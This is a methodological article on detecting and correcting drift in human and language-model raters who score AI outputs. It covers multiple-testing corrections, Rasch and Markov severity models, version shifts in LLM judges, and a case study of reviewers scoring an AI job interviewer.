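The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/80, the next with 0.05 × 2/80, and so on. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0016, 0.0024 and 0.011. The limits are about 0.0006, 0.0013, 0.0019, 0.0025 and 0.0031. The fourth value is below its limit, so if no later value is below its own, the method flags the first four. Bonferroni would flag only the first. However, up to 5% of the Benjamini–Hochberg flags may be false on average,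 which is usually acceptable if a flag leads to a conversation and not a dismissal.

An option that takes less work is to retest flagged raters on a new set of seeds. This reduces four false alarms to an average of 0.2. If each test has 80% power, both will detect a real shift 64% of the time.

Testing the same rater repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm, to 40% over ten independent weekly tests at the 5% level. A CUSUM chart accounts for repeated testing through its alarm threshold, h, but each combination of rater and dimension needs its own chart. With h at 5 and separate sums for upward and downward drift, one chart gives a false alarm about every 465 batches, so 80 charts together give one about every six. Raising h to 8 reduces this to roughly one every 120 batches, while the average time to detect a 0.3-point drift rises only from about six batches to nine.

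### Time in the many-facet Rasch model

A rater model can estimate drift from ordinary ratings as well as seeds. For one dimension, the analyst adds a term for each combination of rater and period:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − ρ − φ_t − τ_k

Here φ_t (phi) is the rater's severity in period t minus their average severity, ρ. On the earlier scale from 0 to 2, if a rater with ρ = 0 has a φ of −0.5 in January and +0.5 in June, the expected score for an output with θ = 1 falls from 1.57 to 1.21.

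Shorter periods show more precisely when a rater's severity changed, but they leave fewer ratings for each estimate. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* notes that a period can be an hour, a day or a whole session, as long as each rater scores several examinees in it. In the earlier example, the standard error of a rater's severity was about 0.30 logits with 30 outputs per period, so the estimates for two periods would have to differ by more than 0.8 logits for the difference to be significant. The Markov model reduces this problem by linking each period's severity to that of the period before.

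The model can't detect shared drift if every output is scored in only one period, for the same reason that it can't compare groups of raters who never score the same outputs. Seeds or rescored old outputs solve this if the analyst gives each one the same θ in every period.

For drift in accuracy and in the use of scale categories, Myford and Wolfe propose separate Rasch indices.

### Can a language model serve as a constant reference?

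A language model can score every output without fatigue, so its scores seem an attractive baseline for human raters. If the raters' factuality scores were 0.2 points above the model's in January and 0.1 below in June, the raters may have become stricter. Testing programmes have looked at combining automated and human scoring before. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) studied ways to monitor both kinds of essay scores over time.

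The standard used to detect drift has to stay the same, and a new version of a model can be a very different rater. In a pre-registered audit, Sunkavalli had twelve models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. All twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so the correlations did not reveal this difference in severity. On four sets of English essays, the standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among the models as between the two trained human raters.

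The audit included five changes of version or generation:

| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could plausibly explain, even after allowing for five comparisons. For someone using Sonnet as a reference, moving from 4.5 to 4.6 would have made human raters appear 133 points more lenient. Agreement with human scores also clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. A change in agreement is still the less useful warning, because it doesn't show the direction or size of the shift in severity.

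Rescoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Sunkavalli also had every model score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. At one of these checks, Sonnet 4 scored none of the 12 because the provider had restricted access to it partway through the study.

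*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. It used open models with fixed weights so that no provider could change them. The newer Qwen was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific explanation for each. A team could adjust for Qwen's shift, but no adjustment to Mistral's scores can restore the lost distinctions between proposals.

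The results for the third model, Gemma, show that unusually good or bad seeds can exaggerate a shift. The newer version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a test set that included deliberately flawed proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary ones, which could be chance.

Fixing the weights prevents these changes, but the gap between human and model scores can still change when the outputs do. On two of Sunkavalli's four English sets, all eleven models were harsher relative to a human rater on strong essays than on weak ones. If a product improved, such a model's scores would drop relative to the human scores, and the raters would seem to have become more lenient. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which proposes CUSUM charts for disagreement between clinicians and an automatic judge, likewise warns that rising disagreement may come from the judge, the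 clinical system or the mix of cases.

Fixed outputs help to separate these explanations. *Who Drifted* (2026) has an automatic judge keep rescoring a set of items with unchanging human labels, so that any change in its scores on them must come from the judge. Its statistical test remains valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. Having human raters score the same kind of set as seeds gives three recognisable patterns:

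| What changed | Raters' scores on seeds | Model's scores on seeds | Gap on new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raters | Change | Stay the same | Changes |
| The model | Stay the same | Change | Changes |
| The outputs | Stay the same | Stay the same | May change |

A language model is therefore most useful for spotting a possible change quickly, since it can score everything. The human scores on seeds show whether the raters caused the change.

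## Correcting scores after raters have drifted or changed

Once an evaluator has traced a change in the scores to the raters, there are four remedies. One is retraining, but it improves only future scores, so it usually has to be combined with one of the other three.

| Remedy | When it suits | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the rater | The rater will keep working | Which dimension has drifted and in which direction, then a new test afterwards |
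| Rescore the affected outputs | The rater has become less accurate, or individual scores matter | When the drift began, and another rater whose standard is sound |
| Adjust the scores | The rater has become stricter or more lenient but still tells good outputs from bad | The size of the shift on each dimension in each period |
| Discard the scores | The scores carry little information, or other raters scored the same outputs | That the remaining scores still cover every system fairly |

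Suppose a rater's factuality scores on seeded items have been 0.3 points too low on average for three weeks, during which the rater scored 750 outputs. Adding 0.3 to each score avoids collecting 750 new ratings, and with 37 seeded items the correction has a standard error of about 0.13. But adding a constant would not fix the scores if the rater had stopped checking claims and was giving nearly everything a 4.

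Adding a constant is also accurate only if the shift came all at once. If the rater's severity grew evenly from zero to 0.6 points over the three weeks, the average shift would still be 0.3. Adding 0.3 throughout would leave the earliest scores 0.3 too high and the latest 0.3 too low, which would favour whichever system the rater scored first.

The Center for Assessment describes an adjustment for exams in which a different group of raters rescores a representative sample of responses. The correction is the difference between the two groups' average scores. It is meant only to make the groups comparable, usually without regard to which was more accurate, so it can pull good new scores towards a poor old standard. An unrepresentative sample does more harm when correcting scores than when only detecting drift. In the earlier trend-scoring example, a half-and-half sample produced a false shift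 of 0.18 points, and subtracting it from the new scores would introduce an error of that size.

Rescoring takes time, and NCES leaves days open for it in NAEP's scoring schedule where possible. If there isn't time to rescore everything, rescoring a random sample from each week can show when the drift began. Rescoring only the suspiciously low scores would bias the average upward, because it would raise scores that were too low by chance without lowering those that were too high by chance.

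Donoghue and Sgammato note that a testing programme sometimes has to treat a question as two different questions on the two occasions and, in the most extreme cases, drop it. An exam's other questions still connect the two occasions, but an evaluator who treats fluency before June and fluency after June as separate scales has nothing to connect them, so the fluency trend has to start again.

### Does feedback restore a rater's standard?

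Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to get feedback on their scoring once, twice or not at all. Both feedback groups showed less severity and leniency than the control group, and the raters who got two rounds fitted the rater model better than those who got one. Two rounds helped raters keep the improvement in severity, and one round helped them keep the improvement in fit. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so chance may be part of it.

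These raters were learning a standard for the first time rather than recovering one. Hoskens and Wilson had planned to compare feedback with a control condition during live exam scoring, but the comparison failed, apparently because of contamination among the leaders of the scoring groups. Raters in live scoring rarely get immediate feedback because it takes too much effort to produce. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, proposes a way to generate it automatically.

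Feedback could also make a rater overcorrect. This can happen even when the average deviation shrinks, because some raters may go past the standard while most move closer to it. Noisy measurements make overcorrection more likely. If a rater is 0.3 points too severe but a small set of seeds gives an estimate of 0.5, raising their scores by half a point will make them 0.2 points too lenient. The closest experimental evidence is the blast-cell study, in which novices who had received feedback while the cells were rare stayed reluctant to report them after they became common again.

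Showing the rater particular outputs, each with its anchor, is probably safer than asking for higher scores in general. The evaluator should then test the rater on new seeds and check the direction of any remaining difference. The analyst must also stop applying the old adjustment when the retraining takes effect.

### Estimating severity for each period

When a rater's severity keeps changing, each period needs its own correction. Separate estimates are noisy when each period has few ratings, so the Markov model mentioned in the discussion of detection assumes that today's severity is probably close to yesterday's:

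log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = 1.7 × (θ − ρ_t − τ_k)

ρ_t = ρ_(t−1) + random step

As before, θ is quality, ρ_t is severity in period t, and τ_k is a threshold, which here is specific to the rater. The 1.7 is a scaling constant, so one unit of severity is 1.7 logits. The random step has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ (sigma). The model estimates σ separately for each rater, and it is small for raters whose severity is steady.

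Suppose a rater's severity was exactly 0.2 yesterday, and the estimate from today's scores alone is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.3. If σ is 0.15, today's scores get a weight of 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.3²), or 0.2, and the combined estimate for today is 0.32. If σ is 0.6, the weight is 0.8 and the combined estimate is 0.68. A sudden change therefore moves the estimate less for a rater who has been steady than for one who hasn't.

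The analyst has to state beforehand how much drift to expect. The default setting has a median σ of about 0.14. In simulations with few ratings per essay, assuming almost no drift flattened real changes, while a very loose setting made steady raters appear to drift.

When two raters scored each simulated essay, linking the periods reduced the typical error in a period's estimated severity from 0.401 to 0.277. But the error in the writers' estimated ability fell only from 0.569 to 0.552, even though the simulated scores came from the Markov model itself, which gave it an advantage. Most of the uncertainty about one essay comes from having only two scores for it. Better severity estimates should matter more for a system's monthly average, because averaging cancels most of the noise in individual scores but not an error in severity.

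The model's developer also tried it on real raters. Ten people scored the same 134 essays by Japanese university students from 1 to 5 over four days, a quarter of the essays each day, and each in a different random order. Five more raters had instructions to distort their scores. The table shows the estimated severity of those five and of two ordinary raters:

| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | σ |
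|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Become stricter each day | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Become more lenient each day | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 13 | Alternate between stricter and more lenient | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 14 | Use mainly 2, 3 and 4 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Use mainly 1, 3 and 5 | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
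| 3 | None | −0.94 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |

The estimates for Raters 11 to 13 moved in the directions these raters were told to drift. The experiment can't show whether the sizes of the estimated shifts are right, since nobody knows how far the raters actually moved. Rater 13 was supposed to be stricter on day 4 than on day 2, yet the two estimates are almost equal, either because the rater didn't become stricter or because the model smoothed out the difference. Rater 4 was not told to drift but had a slightly larger σ than Rater 12, who was.

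Raters 14 and 15 kept a nearly constant severity, so correcting for severity alone would have left their scores unchanged. The problem was visible in both raters' thresholds; Rater 15's were out of order, so neither 2 nor 4 was the most likely score for any essay.

Because the order was random, different raters scored the same essay on different days. If everyone had become stricter by day 4, each essay's day-4 scores would have been lower than its day-1 scores. This comparison is rarely possible in a live product, because raters usually score each month's outputs only in that month.

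Correcting scores for drift doesn't explain why a rater drifts. *Formulation of Grade Response Multilevel DRIFT Model* (2018) describes a model that estimates rater severity in each period. An analyst could add possible causes of drift to it, such as hours worked since the last break, but the paper's tests used only simulated ratings. A model of gradual change fits sudden changes poorly, so after retraining or a new rule, the analyst can treat the rater as a new person from that date.

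### The AI interviewer that seemed not to improve

When the raters on a panel change, their scores can hide real progress. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They scored nine families of checklist items. Five covered the conversation's structure, pacing, coherence, latency (delays in the agent's replies) and handling of interruptions. Three covered freezes, sound quality and audio-visual sync, and the last covered the outcome of the interview. The overall index was the average of the nine, expressed in standard deviations.

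Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. Because A and B scored interviews from the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate the difference between the two reviewers with the additive rater model, using one quality level for each batch instead of one for each output.

On the index, B scored 0.79 standard deviations below A. Knowing the batch explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%. The effect on the trend depended on the measure:

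| Measure | B compared with A | Raw trend per month | Adjusted trend per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index (standard deviations) | −0.79 | +0.002 | +0.102 |
| Critical failures (percentage points) | −2.2 | −1.16 | −0.78 |
| Overall impression (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.059 | +0.034 |

The raw index was nearly flat because two changes nearly cancelled. From 9 May to 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, while reviewer B's share of the work rose from zero to 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. The raw index therefore rose by only 0.13, allowing for rounding. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment for B, rose by 0.124 a month. After smoothing, the total improvement from the end of March to 10 August was 0.53 standard deviations.

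B was stricter on the checklist but flagged fewer critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session. So B's arrival hid the improvement in the index and exaggerated the fall in critical failures. The adjusted trend in critical failures was not significant. A straight line also fits these failures poorly, because their smoothed rate rose from 2.8% to 6.3% by early May and then fell to 2.5%. Zhang and Esposito write that the overall impression drifted down, but their regressions show a small rise that was not significant.

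### Why one correction per reviewer was not enough

B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. The two agreed on whether the video froze but not on how long a pause is too long, which is a matter of degree rather than an event. Adding 0.79 standard deviations to all of B's family scores would have left the latency scores 0.61 too low and made the structure scores 0.66 too high. In the 10 August batch, the agent's latency would then have looked 0.26 worse and its conversation structure 0.28 better than on A's scale, and engineers might have worked on latency unnecessarily.

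With a separate correction for each family of faults, the share of interviews with a conversation structure fault fell from 63% to 23%. Audio-visual sync faults fell from 16% to nearly zero, and latency faults from 28% to 11%. Four families showed no change, although some had almost no faults to begin with. Only the fall in conversation structure faults remained significant after a strict adjustment for testing nine families, while four falls remained significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

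The corrections also assume that the gap between the reviewers stayed the same. In the nine batches that both scored, B's index scores were always lower, but the gap ranged from −0.53 to −0.90. That much variation is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.015). At least one reviewer's standard probably changed, unless one of them got harder interviews in some batches.

The gap was smallest on 1 June, when B scored about half the interviews. If A's standard was steady, adding 0.79 to B's scores overcorrected them by 0.26 and raised that batch's average by about 0.13. For comparison, the largest change that Zhang and Esposito measured around a software update was 0.20. The 1 June gap has a standard error of 0.09, so part of the overcorrection may be noise, but the estimate for a single batch is less reliable than the overall trend. The gap showed no steady trend over the summer, which makes the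 overall rise harder to dismiss.

Estimating a new gap between A and B for every batch would remove the problem, but the trend would then depend entirely on A's scores, and any drift in A's standard would distort it. A model that links each gap to the previous one is a reasonable compromise.

Mark Esposito also has a financial tie to micro1. The firm's event announcement, *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), and Tech Policy Press both list him as its Chief Economist. The firm has an interest in evidence that its agent improved, so an independent analysis of the recordings would be valuable. Zhang and Esposito are fairly restrained, though. They say their data can't show whether the evaluation caused the improvement, and they report the spring rise in critical failures.

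### Why shared drift looks like a change in the system

Reviewers A and B could both have become more lenient. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that their scores couldn't distinguish this from a better agent, and the additive equation shows why. Let q_t be the quality of the system's outputs in period t, b_r the usual effect of rater r, and c_t a change in standards that all raters share in period t:

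score = q_t + b_r + c_t + noise

Now choose any number d. Suppose the system was really d points better in period t and all the raters were d points stricter. The equation becomes

score = (q_t + d) + b_r + (c_t − d) + noise

The two d's cancel, so every rater's expected score for every output is the same as before. Scores that fit one explanation fit the other equally well. In this example, Rater B is always 0.8 points stricter than Rater A:

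| | March | August, if the system improved by 0.5 | August, if both raters became 0.5 more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rater B | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Gap | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Adding raters or outputs would only measure the rise of 0.5 more precisely. A stable gap between the raters doesn't help either, because c_t cancels when one rater's scores are subtracted from the other's. The many-facet Rasch model has the same problem on its logit scale. Any solution needs information that the raters' current scores of new outputs don't contain.

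A record of software updates is a poor substitute for regular evaluation. Most of the movement in Zara's index happened between logged updates, and the largest jump came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last logged update to the live agent. Zhang and Esposito suggest an unlogged change, a silent update by the underlying model's supplier, or a different mix of candidates. The movement could also reflect a shared change in the reviewers' standards. At the estimated rate of movement, a gap of about five weeks between evaluations could miss a change as large as the biggest one around an update, although the plausible range is one to 21 weeks.

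Complaints provide better outside evidence because they don't depend on the reviewers' judgment. From May to mid-September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, and by about 7% a month relative to the number of interviews. The number of interview tickets itself did not fall. The people being interviewed also changed, since referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April but 44% in August, and referred applicants may complain more or less readily than others. The tickets are therefore evidence for the direction of the improvement, but they can't confirm its size.

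### Rescoring fixed old outputs

An old output's quality doesn't change, so scoring it again isolates the raters. If the same rater scores it in March and August, q and b cancel and the difference is

August score − March score = c_August − c_March + noise

Suppose a panel's average for new outputs rises from 3.4 in March to 3.9 in August. In August the same panel rescores a random sample of the March outputs, which now average 3.7. The raters have become 0.3 points more lenient, and the system has improved by only 0.2.

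The August scores alone give the same answer, because 3.9 − 3.7 is also 0.2. The comparison works even if everyone on the panel has left since March, as long as the current raters score the old and new outputs in random order without knowing which is which. It also works after a policy change, because rescoring the March outputs under August's safety rules puts both months on the new standard. This is usually more useful than adjusting the new scores to fit rules no longer in use.

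Zara's reviewers could run this test because the interviews were recorded. Individual scores on the index had a standard deviation of about 0.89. If one reviewer scored 100 recordings from the start of the period and 100 from the end, in mixed order, the difference between the two average scores would have a standard error of about 0.13, which is small enough to distinguish an improvement of 0.53 from none.

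Drift may not affect all outputs equally. Suppose raters have become 0.5 points more lenient on poor outputs but haven't changed on good ones. If half the old outputs are poor, the measured drift is 0.25. If only a fifth of the new outputs are poor, drift raises their average by only 0.1, so subtracting 0.25 would make that average 0.15 points too low. Estimating the shift separately for low and high original scores, as Donoghue and Sgammato do, reduces this error.

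Re-scoring old outputs underestimates drift if raters remember their earlier scores and repeat them. If they do this for 40% of the outputs and the true drift is 0.3 points, the measured drift is only 0.18, and the remaining 0.12 is mistaken for a change in the system. It helps to draw a new sample from a large archive each time, or to give the old outputs to raters who have never seen them. An output is no longer suitable for this check once a trainer has discussed it with the panel. An automatic judge could have a similar problem if its training data included the outputs and their scores.

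Raters may also recognise an old model's style without remembering the particular answer. If they expect the old model to be worse, they may mark it down, which would make the new system's lead look larger than it is.

An answer that named a country's president correctly in March may be wrong by August. A careful rater who checks it in August will lower its factuality score without having become stricter. The evaluator can tell raters to judge each answer by the facts on the day the system gave it, or leave such answers out of the set. Fluency scores are less affected, so an outdated answer may still be usable for that dimension.

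Old outputs also lack new kinds of mistakes. If the old system never gave citations, its answers can't show whether raters have become more lenient about invented ones. NAEP has a similar problem with new types of student response. According to NCES, staff add notes to the scoring and training materials on how they applied the scoring guide to these responses. Such notes help later raters apply the same rule, but measuring drift on a new kind of output still requires examples of it.

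The evaluator therefore needs to replace the set gradually. Before retiring the old set, the evaluator can have raters score it together with the new one once, to see how the two sets' averages compare. Each replacement adds some error to comparisons with earlier rounds. If each adds an independent standard error of 0.1 points, a comparison across four replacements has a standard error of 0.2 points. The evaluator can still compare directly with the first round by keeping a small core of outputs that don't go out of date and rarely showing them to raters.
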